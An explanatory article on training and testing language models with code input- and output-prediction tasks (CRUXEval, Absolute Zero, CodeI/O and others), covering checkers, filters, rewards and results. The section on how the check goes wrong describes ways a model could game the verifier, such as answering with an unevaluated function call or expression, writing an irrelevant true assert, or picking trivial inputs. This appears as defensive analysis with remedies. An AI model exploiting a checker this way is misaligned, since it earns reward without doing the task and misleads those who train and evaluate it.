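# Input prediction and output prediction: training language models on reasoning tasks checked by running code

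## What are input prediction and output prediction?

Input prediction and output prediction are two reasoning tasks for language models. Both start from a short program that a computer has already run. In output prediction, the model is given the program and its input, and must state the result without running anything. In input prediction, the model is given the program and the result, and must find an input that produces it. Researchers first used the two tasks to test how well models understand code. Since 2025 they have also used them for training, partly in the hope that this improves reasoning in areas far from programming. The main dispute is over how much it does.

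### One program, three tasks

Here is a function in Python that adds up the even numbers in a list:

```python
def f(nums):
    total = 0
    for n in nums:
        if n % 2 == 0:
            total += n
    return total
```

The expression `n % 2` is the remainder after dividing n by 2, so the `if` line lets only even numbers through. On the input [3, 4, 6], the function skips the 3, adds the 4 and the 6, and returns 10. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes the program, input and output as a triple (p, i, o), where o = p(i). In each task, one member of the triple is hidden and the model has to supply it.

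Gu, Rozière and colleagues (2024), in *CRUXEval*, write the input and output tasks as unfinished lines of test code. For this function they would look like this:

```python
assert f([3, 4, 6]) == ??    # output prediction
assert f(??) == 10           # input prediction
```

An `assert` line raises an error unless its statement is true, so a computer can check the model's answer by filling it in and running the line.

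Output prediction has one right answer, 10, which a model can reach by following the program line by line. Input prediction usually has many right answers, which here include [10], [4, 6] and [-2, 12, 7]. For some programs, a model can find the input by working backwards from the output. A prompt in *CodeCrash* (2025) includes an example in which the function returns x + 1 and the output is 17, so the input must be 16. The even-number function can't be reversed this way, because 10 doesn't show how many numbers were in the list or which odd ones the loop skipped. The model has to construct a list that produces 10, perhaps by trying a few.

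The third task, program induction, hides the function and shows examples of inputs with their outputs. One example is too few to identify the function, since "add the last two numbers" also turns [3, 4, 6] into 10. Three may also be too few. If the other two are [1, 2] giving 2 and [5] giving 0, "drop the first number and add the rest" fits all three, and it takes another example, such as [2, 5] giving 2, to rule it out. The *Absolute Zero* system deals with this by showing the model a short description of the program and half of the examples, and holding back the other half to check the model's answer.

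Many papers name the three tasks after forms of inference in logic. Output prediction is deduction, since the result follows necessarily from the program and input. Program induction is induction, the step from cases to a general rule. Input prediction is abduction, reasoning from an observed result back to something that would explain it. *Unveiling the Magic of Code Reasoning through Reflective Hypothesis Decomposition and Amendment*, by Zhao, Ji and colleagues, used these labels in February 2025, and *Absolute Zero* used them three months later. "Abduction" fits least well, because it ordinarily means looking for the best explanation, while the usual check accepts any input that produces the output, so [10] and [-2, 12, 7] earn the same score. Zhao, Ji and colleagues, however, ask for the simplest input when several would work.

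### How models learn from such tasks

A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. For the running example, it might be "3 is odd, skip it; 4 is even, total 4; 6 is even, total 10; so the answer is 10." *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models would do this when the prompt included a handful of worked examples, and that their accuracy on arithmetic word problems then rose sharply. The benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Smaller models of that time wrote fluent but illogical steps. In two control experiments, the model wrote either a row of dots in place of the reasoning or the reasoning after the answer, and it did about as well as when it answered outright. This suggests that the content of the steps matters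 and that they have to come before the answer.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example responses. Each example consists of a question x, a chain of thought c and a correct answer y. Training adjusts the parameters to lower −log π(c, y | x), where π(c, y | x) is the probability the model assigns to that exact response. People or a stronger model must supply the reasoning, and the trained model will tend to copy any mistakes in it.

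*Tulu 3* (2024), a published recipe for training open models, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method that does not use the worked reasoning. The model writes its own chain of thought, and a fixed rule scores the final answer, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Training adjusts the parameters to raise the expected score. Each sampled attempt is called a rollout. Suppose a model makes ten rollouts on the running example's output task. Three give the correct answer, 10, and seven give 13 because the model also added the 3. The solve rate is 0.3, and training makes text like that in the three successful rollouts more likely. Because the score depends only on the final answer, that text may include lucky guesses or errors that cancel out.

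Test results usually come as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a way to estimate it. Draw n attempts on a problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

then average over all problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a, so the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one. With ten rollouts and three right, pass@1 is 0.3, the same as the solve rate, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83, and Chen and colleagues show that this formula is biased. The choice of k can change the picture a great deal. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming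 exercises, with one attempt each, and 70.2% with a hundred.

### Early history, 2014 to 2024

Output prediction is older than today's language models. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network with about 2.5 million parameters to read short Python programs and produce the number they print. A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a running memory. One of the programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, adds 1500 and then 7567, and prints 25011. The programs could contain addition, subtraction, multiplication, `if` statements and loops, but no loop inside another loop. They took no input, so each example was a pair of program and output rather than a triple of program, input and output.

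The network started with no information about Python or even numbers, so it had to learn from examples alone that "+" means addition and that 7 follows 6. Training without ordering the programs by difficulty went badly on the harder ones. Starting with easy programs and moving up sometimes went badly too, and in some settings it did worse than no ordering. The best schedule raised the difficulty over time while always mixing in some hard programs. With it, the network added two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. But Zaremba and Sutskever gave the network the correct earlier digits when they scored each digit of an answer, and they acknowledge that accuracy would almost surely fall if the network had to produce the whole number unaided.

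Seven years later, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, examined why much larger models could write a program that solved a task and still fail to predict what a program of that kind returns. They attributed this partly to the transformer, the network design behind most language models. A transformer that has to answer at once makes a single pass through a fixed number of layers, however many steps the program takes. They therefore gave the model a scratchpad, a space for intermediate results before the answer. For programs, they filled it with the execution trace, which records each line as it runs and the values of the variables at that point. On the running example, the trace would show `total` going from 0 to 4 to 10 as the loop goes through the list.

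On small synthetic programs, a model of 137 billion parameters got 20% of outputs right when fine-tuned to answer directly and 41.5% when fine-tuned to write the trace first, in a "scratchpad". Programs written by people were harder. These came from MBPP, a collection of simple Python problems, and a problem counted only if the model got all three of its test inputs right. With just 374 training problems, the scratchpad model got 5.1% right and the direct model 10.3%. Nye and colleagues then had the model write about 17,000 new programs, ran them in an interpreter, and trained on the results. The scratchpad model rose to 17.3% and the direct model fell to 5.1%. Adding traces and single-line examples from other collections raised the scratchpad model to 26.6%. The MBPP figures cover only the 212 problems whose traces fit into the model's limit of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

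Two details of that work are relevant to later research. The model trained on execution traces became somewhat worse at writing programs, solving 54% of MBPP problems compared with the original model's 62%, so learning to execute code did not automatically help it write code. Nye and colleagues also proposed reinforcement learning as the next step, in which they would reward correct answers and let the model find its own way to use the scratchpad, hoping that the skill would transfer to other tasks.

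Gu and colleagues describe CRUXEval, introduced in January 2024, as the first test of input prediction. It consists of 800 Python functions, each 3 to 13 lines long and each with one input and its output. Models predict inputs in CRUXEval-I and outputs in CRUXEval-O. To generate functions, the researchers gave Code Llama 34B, an open model from Meta, the name of one of 69 built-in Python methods for strings, lists and dictionaries, and asked it to write a function using that method, along with five inputs to try. Every prompt also contained two handwritten examples. Using the same pair of examples each time yielded only some 5,000 different functions in about 60,000 attempts, so the researchers rotated through 25 pairs. This produced 102,000 functions and 489,306 input-output pairs, with the outputs obtained by running the code.

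Gu and colleagues then filtered the functions to get problems that a good programmer could solve in a minute or so without notes, and that tested reasoning about code rather than arithmetic. The filters kept functions of 75 to 300 characters that used all their arguments, finished within two seconds without errors, and always gave the same result. They removed anything with imports, side effects, decimal numbers or true division. Other operations on whole numbers had to involve at least one number no larger than 3. Strictly applied, this last rule would exclude the running example, because its final step adds 4 and 6. Gu and colleagues drew the final 800 at random from the remaining functions, after resampling experiments showed that a set of this size could reliably distinguish a stronger model from a weaker one. A model's score still varies by about 1.5 percentage points depending on which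 problems are drawn, so a small gap on CRUXEval is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

The first scores, as pass@1 in percent, were these:

| Model | Inputs, direct answer | Inputs, chain of thought | Outputs, direct answer | Outputs, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 13B | 39.0 | 39.1 | 38.4 | 39.3 |
| Code Llama 34B | 46.5 | 50.4 | 41.1 | 46.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.2 | 49.1 | 50.0 | 63.3 |
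| GPT-4 | 67.1 | 74.8 | 63.4 | 81.9 |

According to the paper's abstract, GPT-4 with chain of thought did best, scoring 75% on input prediction and 81% on output prediction, against 50% and 46% for Code Llama 34B. The GPT models date from October 2023, so these results are a historical baseline. Chain of thought helped more with outputs than with inputs, most visibly for GPT-3.5, which gained 13 points on outputs and nothing on inputs. Gu and colleagues find this intuitive, because predicting an output only requires stepping through the program, while finding an input takes harder reasoning. GPT-4 still made some simple errors. One function returns "Half Life" for numbers between 0 and 1000 (except 6174) and "Not found" otherwise, but GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" for 6173, which is outside that range.

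The scores also showed that a model can get better at writing code without getting better at reading it, though the two had looked like a single ability. WizardCoder 34B, a version of Code Llama 34B with extra training on data derived from OpenAI's models, had raised the HumanEval score from 53.7% to 73.2%, but it did no better on CRUXEval than the model it came from. Gu and colleagues left open whether training on execution would improve code writing.

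### From test to training method

*CRUXEval* already included a small training experiment. It fine-tuned Code Llama 34B on nearly 140,000 examples generated the same way as the test, half of them using the test's own functions with different inputs. The model matched GPT-4's accuracy when answering directly, but levelled off below 70% on both tasks. For the rest of 2024, researchers used the tasks mainly to test models. *CRUXEVAL-X* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) extended them to 19 programming languages, where GPT-4o scored around 70%. One exception was *SemCoder* (2024), a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to reason about what programs do. Answering directly, it scored 46.9% on input prediction and 47.9% on output prediction, close to GPT-3.5.

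In 2025, training on these tasks became a research line of its own. In February, *CODEI/O* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) turned existing code into 3.5 million input and output prediction examples for a model to imitate. In May, *Absolute Zero* had a model write its own triples and learn from them by reinforcement learning, and in July, *CodeReasoner* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to both input and output prediction. These tasks were attractive partly because they could supply scarce training data. Li and colleagues point out that mathematics and code writing have plenty of structured training data while logic puzzles and scientific reasoning have little, and they expect ordinary programs to contain many of the missing patterns of reasoning. An interpreter can produce correct answers for such programs in almost any quantity.

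In December 2025, *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* still ranked input and output prediction as the most common reasoning tasks for evaluating new models. But a CRUXEval score now means something different for a model trained on this kind of question, so Zhao, Wu and colleagues count CRUXEval as in-distribution, meaning of the same kind as the training data. They put more weight on mathematics and code-writing tests that their model never trained on.

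## How can a computer check the answers without human labels?

Nobody has to write an answer key for these tasks, because running the program produces one. A Python interpreter, called the executor, runs each program to create the task and often runs it again to check the model's answer. The executor should sit in an isolated environment.

The resulting answer key records what a program does, which may differ from what its author meant. One CRUXEval function takes two arguments called `prefix` and `s`, and returns `str.removeprefix(prefix, s)`. This cuts `s` off the start of `prefix`, although the names suggest the reverse. Given 'hymi' and 'hymifulhxhzpnyihyf', it returns 'hymi' unchanged. GPT-4 answered 'fulhxhzpnyihyf', and Gu and colleagues suspect that the variable name misled it. A person labelling the example by hand could easily make the same mistake. Because the key comes from running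 the code, a program with a bug can still make a good task, as long as the bug gives the same result every time.

### One task from start to finish

The executor runs the even-number function f on [3, 4, 6] and gets 10. If the program passes some filters, the system stores the triple (f, [3, 4, 6], 10). It then writes a prompt that leaves out either the input list or the output.

The prompt also has to specify the answer's format so that a program can find the answer in the model's text. *ASTOR* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) trains one model on several coding tasks, including input and output prediction. Its prompt requires the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. A regular expression, which is a search pattern for text, checks that both parts are present and not empty.

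The model writes its answer as a complete `assert` line, but the checker takes the predicted value and builds its own line around it. If the checker ran the model's line as written, a model asked for an input that produces 10 could pass by writing a true but irrelevant line such as `assert f([]) == 0`.

If the checker's line runs without an error, the answer is right, and the system turns that result into a reward. Checking short programs takes little time. The script that Gu and colleagues published for CRUXEval scores a file of answers to all 800 functions in about a minute.

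### The two checking rules

Write o′ for an output that the model proposes and i′ for an input that it proposes. The rules are:

- Output prediction: o′ is correct if o′ = o.
- Input prediction: i′ is correct if p(i′) = o.

The checker can compare a predicted output with the stored one, but it has to run the program again on a predicted input, because many inputs can give the same output. If it compared inputs directly, it would reject a correct answer such as [10] for not matching the stored [3, 4, 6]. Infinitely many lists give 10, so even a model that understood the function perfectly would almost always fail.

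In an example from Zhao and colleagues' *Absolute Zero*, a function keeps running totals of a list of numbers, looks for two totals that differ by a target value, and returns the earlier one. The model had to find a list and a target for which the function returns 1. It tried several small inputs, worked through each step by step, and chose the list [2, -1, 1] with target 1. The stored input was different, but the model's answer counted as correct because it also made the function return 1.

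Every input task made this way has at least one answer, the original input i, because the executor obtained o by running p on i. Choosing the output first would lose this guarantee. For example, no list of whole numbers makes the even-number function return 7, because a sum of even numbers is even, so a model could never earn a reward on that task. Even when an answer exists, it can still be hard to find, because some programs are very hard to run backwards.

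Comparing answers as text would reject {2, 1} when the stored answer is {1, 2}, although they are the same set. Zhao and colleagues therefore have Python evaluate both answers and compare the resulting values. They describe the comparison as type-aware, and it does distinguish the number 10 from the string '10'. But Python treats 10 and 10.0 as equal, and also True and 1, so a model that answers 1 for a function returning True would still pass.

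Decimal numbers cause a different problem because computers store most of them only approximately. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a model that answers 0.3 would be wrong under exact equality. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (Maimon, Yoran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, trains models to predict what a program prints. It allows a difference of 0.00001 between decimal numbers. If this tolerance is a fixed distance, a wrong answer of 0 passes when the true output is 0.000003. CRUXEval avoids the issue by leaving out programs that use decimals.

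### Filtering out unsuitable programs

Some programs crash, never finish, damage the computer or give a different result each time. The filters have to remove these programs before they become tasks.

Crashes are the easiest to deal with, since the executor can discard any program that raises an error. Endless programs are harder, because there is no general way to know in advance whether a program will stop, so researchers set a time limit. Gu and colleagues used two seconds when building CRUXEval, and Chen and colleagues allow five seconds when checking an answer in *ASTOR*. Researchers can also limit the size of the execution trace. Maimon and colleagues drop programs whose trace has more than 10,000 events or exceeds a megabyte.

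In *ExecVerify*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026) report how much such filters remove. They had a model write programs with inputs, then altered the inputs automatically to get more examples. Dropping examples that caused errors, timed out or produced overlong outputs cut the original examples by 16% (from 239,992 to 201,537) and the altered ones by 20% (from 239,466 to 191,463).

For safety, Zhao and colleagues reject programs that use any of 15 listed Python modules or functions. Some are evidently banned to protect the computer, such as `subprocess`, which can start other programs. But the list can't cover everything, since Python's built-in `open` function can overwrite a file without importing a module. A sandbox, which limits what the program can reach, gives stronger protection. Chen and colleagues use a Docker container, which has its own file system, and cap the resources it can use.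 Zhao and colleagues ran their own executor but recommend that others use a hosted service such as E2B because it is safer.

The list also includes `random`, `datetime` and `time`, because a program that uses them may return a different output on a later run, and the stored output would then be wrong. *Absolute Zero* therefore accepts only deterministic programs, defined as those that return the same output on every run, for every possible input. No finite number of runs can prove that a program is deterministic. To save computation, Zhao and colleagues run each program twice on the stored input and require the outputs to match.

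Two runs are a weak test. Suppose a program takes a rare second branch with probability q, and that branch gives a different output. The two runs match if both take the common branch or both take the rare one:

P(match) = (1 − q)² + q²

With q = 0.01, this is 0.9801 + 0.0001 = 0.9802, so the program passes about 98% of the time. Catching it with 95% probability would take around 300 runs.

The programs most likely to escape detection are also the least harmful, however. With q = 0.01, the stored output is almost certainly the common one, so a model that predicts the common output is almost always marked correct. The harm is greater when the branches are equally likely. Two runs then match half the time, and even a model that fully understands the program can predict the stored output only half the time.

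Two runs can also agree because they happened under the same conditions. A program that returns today's date would pass, which is a good reason to ban `datetime` outright. Less obviously, the order of strings in a Python set can, by default, change each time the interpreter starts, but it stays the same while the interpreter is running. The check that Zhao and colleagues print makes both calls in one interpreter session, so a program that turns a set of strings into a list could pass and then return a different list in a later session. Gu and colleagues list set ordering among the things they tried to filter out. Using one session does help catch a program that returns the number of times it has been called, since the two results differ.

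### From a verdict to a reward

The check gives a yes or a no, and reinforcement learning needs a number. Researchers have chosen quite different ones:

| System | Correct | Wrong, but in the right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Absolute Zero* | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| *ExecVerify*, input prediction | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| *ASTOR* | 1 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

The *ASTOR* figures follow from its formula, which bases half of the reward on the task and half on the format. A correct answer in the right format earns 0.5 for each, or 1 in total. A wrong answer in the right format earns only the 0.5 for format. A badly formatted answer gets a task score of −0.1, which is halved to contribute −0.05 to the reward.

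In *ExecVerify*, output prediction is worth up to 2 points, half of which depend on questions about intermediate steps. Tang and colleagues don't ask such questions for input prediction, since several different inputs may be right. They give a correct input 2 points so that both tasks use the same scale.

The differences in reward values are smaller than they look because training methods commonly subtract the average reward from each rollout's reward and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. Zhao and colleagues do this across all rollouts for the same kind of task, while *ASTOR* and *ExecVerify* do it across rollouts for the same question. In the earlier example of ten rollouts with three correct, if all ten have the right format, a correct rollout scores 1.53 after this adjustment and a wrong one scores −0.65, whether the original rewards were 1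 and −1, 2 and 0, or 1 and −0.5.

What does matter is the treatment of badly formatted answers. Suppose instead that three of the ten rollouts are correct, five are wrong and two have the wrong format. Applying the same adjustment to each set of rewards gives:

| Reward values | Correct | Wrong, but in the right format | Wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1 | 1.53 | −0.65 | −0.65 |
| 1, −0.5, −1 (*Absolute Zero*) | 1.48 | −0.45 | −1.10 |
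| 1, 0.5, −0.05 (*ASTOR*) | 1.26 | −0.11 | −1.61 |

With *ASTOR*'s values, training mostly discourages the two badly formatted answers and barely discourages the wrong ones. This may help early in training, when a model is still learning the format. Once every answer has the right format, the three schemes again give identical results. Chen and colleagues describe the equal weighting of task and format as their own design choice and say others can adjust it.

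### How the check goes wrong

A checker can reject a right answer or reward one that the model hasn't earned. Most wrongful rejections are caused by the answer's format. A model that works out 10 but omits the answer tags gets the lowest reward in the table. If the output is the string 'Half Life' and the model leaves off the quotation marks, Python can't evaluate the answer. Time limits can also cause correct inputs to be rejected. If a function counts down from n to zero and then returns 0, an input of a trillion is correct, but the executor would time out long before the program finished.

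Unearned rewards are harder to spot. The simplest kind comes from outputs that are easy to guess. The 'Half Life' function that GPT-4 kept getting wrong has only two possible outputs, and Gu and colleagues report that other models sometimes got it right. Their success doesn't show that they understood the function better, since a random guess would be right half the time. With five attempts, random guessing would be right at least once 97% of the time, so pass@5 is nearly meaningless on such tasks.

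Maimon and colleagues deal with a related issue in tasks built from solutions to programming-contest problems. All correct solutions to a problem print the same output for a given test, so a model could learn that output without following the code. They therefore keep at most four correct solutions per problem from each of the two models that wrote the solutions.

Another remedy is to remove tasks that a model already gets right too often. Tang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, attempt each output task ten times, and kept only the tasks it solved at most three times. This left 119,358 of the 393,000 examples that had run successfully. A model guessing at random between True and False would have only a 17% chance of solving a task three times or fewer, so the filter should remove most True-or-False tasks. However, the model also keeps failing tasks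 whose stored answers are wrong, so the filter can't distinguish them from very hard tasks and may raise the share of faulty tasks in the dataset.

A model could also pass the check by restating the question. In the output-prediction check that Zhao and colleagues print, Python loads the program before evaluating the model's answer. If the model answered `f([3, 4, 6])`, Python would run the function, get 10 and find that it equals the stored output. The answer `4 + 6` would also pass because Python would do the addition. The *ASTOR* prompt forbids both kinds of answer. It asks for a literal, meaning a value written out in full, with no function calls or unsimplified expressions.

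Telling the model in the prompt to answer with a literal value is weak protection during reinforcement learning, because the model would still earn the reward if it ignored the instruction. It is safer for the checker to enforce the rule. Python's standard function `ast.literal_eval` can do this, since it reads numbers, strings, lists and similar values but rejects function calls and sums. It would also help with input prediction, where a checker that pastes the model's text straight into `f(...)` may run any code the text contains.

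Input prediction has its own weakness, because an easy input may avoid the hard part of the program. In the running example, the input [10] requires no adding up and no skipping of odd numbers. The `removeprefix` example is even easier. To get 'hymi', a model can give 'hymi' as the first argument and an empty string as the second, which leaves nothing to remove. These answers are correct under the rule, and finding them takes some understanding of the function, but they earn the same reward as an input that exercises every line. The difficulty filter in *ExecVerify* doesn't address this, because it measures how often a model predicts the output, and a program whose output is hard to predict can still have an obvious input.

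Finally, a model can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. If it misreads the even-number function as "add the last two numbers", it still earns the full reward on [3, 4, 6]. Running the program on more inputs would expose the mistake, since [4, 6, 3] gives 10 under the real function and 9 under the misreading.

Results from Tang and colleagues suggest that this gap between answers and understanding can be large. They tested their models on REval, which includes questions about a program's final output and about the path that execution takes through its lines. A model rewarded only for final answers got 82.3% of the outputs right but 51.4% of the path questions. A model also rewarded for intermediate steps scored 83.2% and 73.0%, so checking outputs alone would barely distinguish the two. The scores show that correct outputs are poor evidence that a model can follow the steps, though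 they don't prove that any particular correct output came from faulty reasoning, because the path questions are separate from the output questions.

### What people still decide

The executor can check whether an answer is right but not whether the question is worth asking, so people still choose the programs, or at least the process that produces them. For reinforcement learning, Maimon and colleagues started from about 12,200 contest problems and produced about 143,000 combinations of program, input and output. Tang and colleagues had a model write programs that used each method of Python's built-in types. Nearly half of the tasks that passed their filters involve manipulating strings.

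The filters also involve judgement. The threshold of three successes in ten is relative to the model making the attempts, so tasks that were hard for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct may be trivial for a stronger model. Leaving out decimals makes the check more reliable, but the model then gets no training on them. Zhao and colleagues leave more of these decisions to the model than most researchers do. Their system starts from a single function that returns its input unchanged, and the model writes all the other programs. Even so, they chose the programming language, the banned modules, the number of test runs and the size of the rewards.

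## How is existing code turned into training tasks, and does imitating worked answers help?

Public code collections already contain millions of programs, but few can be used for training unchanged, because many read other files, draw charts or won't run by themselves. They also lack written explanations of how the output follows from the input, which a model needs for imitation training. Researchers have mostly had a stronger language model clean up the programs and write the explanations.

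*SemCoder* was an early, small version of this approach. GPT-3.5 wrote programming problems based on snippets of existing code, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the solutions, along with explanations called monologues. A forward monologue goes through the program from input to output. A backward monologue starts from the output and works out what the input must have been like, without trying to determine every value. For example, if a function returns a sorted list, the original order is lost, so the model can only work out which values the input needs and then pick an order. The researchers kept a monologue only if its final answer was right.

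The model they trained, DeepSeekCoder 6.7B, rose from 39.5% to 62.5% on CRUXEval-I and from 41.2% to 65.1% on CRUXEval-O when it reasoned before answering. The researchers also compared different kinds of reasoning text by training the same model on the same programs. Execution traces in the scratchpad format gave 48.8% on CRUXEval-I and 50.6% on CRUXEval-O, more concise traces gave 52.1% and 55.6%, and monologues gave 61.8% and 63.5%. The traces were correct by construction, while some monologues reached the right answer through a wrong assumption, so the form of the explanation mattered more than its reliability for this model.

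Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Semantics Help?*, report that their results conflict with this, but they tested adding execution information to examples of fixing bugs, in several formats including *SemCoder*'s. Without this information, a DeepSeek-Coder model scored 61.9% on CRUXEval-I and 56.6% on CRUXEval-O. With it, scores ranged from 59.5% to 62.0% on CRUXEval-I and from 54.2% to 58.1% on CRUXEval-O. This is good evidence against adding traces to bug-fixing data, but little evidence about training on input and output prediction directly.

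### From a raw file to a question

Li and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, starting with about 810,500 Python files from three sources. Some 427,000 came from an in-house collection, where they kept a file only if a small model could complete a function from it between 10% and 90% of the time. Another 369,000 came from Python-Edu, a public set of 7.7 million educational files, after the researchers used language models to sort the files by type and removed pure algorithms and anything that needed no reasoning. The remaining 14,500 came from algorithm libraries, mathematical puzzles and programming-contest sites.

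DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, then rewrote each file. It moved the main logic into functions, removed printing, plotting and file handling, and added one main function that takes an input and returns an output. It also described the input and output, wrote a question in plain language, and wrote a second program to generate inputs. For the even-number function from earlier, the question might be "Given a list of whole numbers, what is the sum of the even ones?" and the generator might look like this:

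```python
import random

def input_generator():
    length = random.randint(3, 8)
    return {"nums": [random.randint(0, 20) for _ in range(length)]}
```

The generator can use random numbers because it only supplies inputs, but the function itself must be deterministic.

Rewriting could change a file a great deal. In one example from Li and colleagues, the raw file was a sketch for working out the shape of a road from a vehicle's vertical acceleration. It had dots where the data should be, and one line set a variable to the text "call above algorithm". DeepSeek-V2.5 turned it into a working function that calculates speeds and displacements. The subject and a few formulas came from the file, but the model wrote most of the working program.

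The executor ran each function on generated inputs, with a limit of five seconds. The researchers also kept inputs and outputs small enough for a model to reasonably write out. They had to be under 1,024 bytes in total, with fewer than 20 items in any list and fewer than 100 characters in any string. The researchers took up to three input-output pairs per file from the in-house collection, six from Python-Edu and ten from the smaller sources. Each pair could supply both an input question and an output question.

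This process produced 3.5 million examples from 454,900 files, split about evenly between input prediction and output prediction. It kept about 70% of the in-house files and 96% of those from the small sources, but only 38% of the Python-Edu files.

Each prompt contains the plain-language question, the description of inputs and outputs, either the input or the output, and the program as a reference. The model is instructed to answer without writing code. A CRUXEval problem, by contrast, gives only the function, without explaining its purpose.

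### The worked answers

Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 write all the reasoning. They considered generating it automatically from execution traces, but traces only run from input to output, so they don't show how to work back from an output to an input. They also expected text built from templates to be too rigid.

One of their examples is a function that returns the smallest number of coins needed to make an amount. For an amount of 25 with coins worth 1, 4 and 7, the response compares combinations with three, two, one and no 7s, and correctly answers 4. It solves the coin puzzle directly, as someone who had never seen the code might, rather than following the function's recursive calls (its calls to itself on smaller amounts).

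For the input question, the response has to give coin values and an amount that needs exactly four coins. After several attempts, it gives 13 with coins worth 1, 2 and 5, which is correct because 5 + 5 + 2 + 1 = 13. An earlier step wrongly gives 4 + 1 + 1 as the best way to make 6 from coins worth 1, 3 and 4, when 3 + 3 uses fewer coins. A check of the final answer would not catch this mistake.

DeepSeek-V2.5 answered only about half of the questions correctly, but Li and colleagues kept the wrong responses in CodeI/O. They also made a second version, CodeI/O++, in which the model got another try at each question it had missed. For an output question, they told it only that its answer was wrong. For an input question, they also told it what its input had produced. The second try fixed about 16% of the wrong input answers and 10% of the wrong output answers. The rate may have been higher for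 inputs because the feedback was more informative. Well over 40% of the examples still ended in a wrong answer.

Each CodeI/O++ training example joins the first attempt, its verdict, and any second attempt and verdict into one response. The model therefore learns to write the verdicts too, even though no executor checks its answers when it is in use.

In Li and colleagues' example, the function finds the shortest run of neighbouring numbers that adds up to at least a target, and the model has to find an input for which that run has length 4. It first proposes a target of 10 and the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], because 2, 3, 4 and 5 add up to 14. It overlooks the shorter run 3, 4 and 5, which adds up to 12 and makes the function return 3. Its second list, [1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 1], is correct, but the model again finds one run of four numbers that is large enough and doesn't check the shorter ones. The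 answer was right by luck, but it passed the check when the code was run, and Li and colleagues present it as a successful correction.

### Results on four models

Li and colleagues trained four base models, all released in 2024, on CodeI/O or CodeI/O++. They then gave each one the same general instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow a wide range of requests. The comparison models either skipped the extra stage or spent it on another dataset. There were four of these:

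- WebInstruct, questions and answers from the web
- OpenMathInstruct-2, mathematics problems
- OpenCoder-SFT-Stage-1, questions and answers about programming and computer science
- Python-Edu, raw code files

The researchers used 3.5 million examples from each of the first two, to match the size of CodeI/O, and the whole of the others. The scores below are averages over 14 tests, in percent:

| Model | No extra stage | Best rival dataset | CodeI/O | CodeI/O++ |
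|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 54.8 | 55.2 | 57.2 | 57.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.2 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite 16B | 51.6 | 52.1 | 53.6 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 59.5 | 60.4 | 60.9 | 61.5 |

CodeI/O had a higher average score than every alternative tested, and it raised the average by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with skipping the extra training stage. For Qwen, it also beat the full OpenMathInstruct-2, which has four times as many examples and averaged 56.0. Raw code added at most half a point, so the benefit came from the researchers' changes to the files.

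The gains are modest but probably not due to chance. Judging by the sizes of the test sets, random variation in the questions shifts a 14-test average by about a third of a point, and differences between training runs would add to that. By the same estimate, the advantage of CodeI/O++ over CodeI/O is less certain. It was clear on Llama, less clear on Qwen and Gemma, and absent on DeepSeek. When Li and colleagues repeated the Qwen experiment with the public *Tulu 3* data for instruction tuning, the average was 48.1 without the extra stage, 50.0 with CodeI/O and 49.7 with CodeI/O++.

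A larger problem is that three of the 14 tests measure input or output prediction, which the models practiced in training, so improvement on them is expected. These are the two halves of CRUXEval, and LeetCode-O, in which the model predicts outputs from the description of a programming problem without seeing any code. Without those three, the gain from CodeI/O falls from 2.4 points to 2.1 for Qwen, from 1.9 to 0.9 for Llama, from 2.0 to 1.0 for DeepSeek and from 1.4 to 0.9 for Gemma.

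The comparison with mathematics data also changes on the other 11 tests, where OpenMathInstruct-2 beats CodeI/O by 0.6 points on Llama and 0.4 on Gemma, while CodeI/O stays ahead on Qwen and DeepSeek. CodeI/O++ does slightly better than the mathematics data on Llama and ties with it on Gemma. OpenMathInstruct-2 also has an advantage, because its creators built it from the training problems of two of the 11 tests. Still, the evidence that predicting inputs and outputs teaches general reasoning better than other data does comes mainly from Qwen and DeepSeek, which were both already specialised coding models.

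### What the gain depends on

Li and colleagues varied the training data for Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B to find out what mattered:

| First-stage training data | Examples (millions) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.8 |
| All of CodeI/O | 3.52 | 57.2 |
| Random subset, about half | 1.59 | 56.7 |
| Correct responses only | 1.79 | 56.5 |
| Wrong responses replaced by the bare correct answer | 3.52 | 56.6 |
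| Without the in-house files | 1.84 | 56.3 |
| Without the Python-Edu files | 1.89 | 57.0 |

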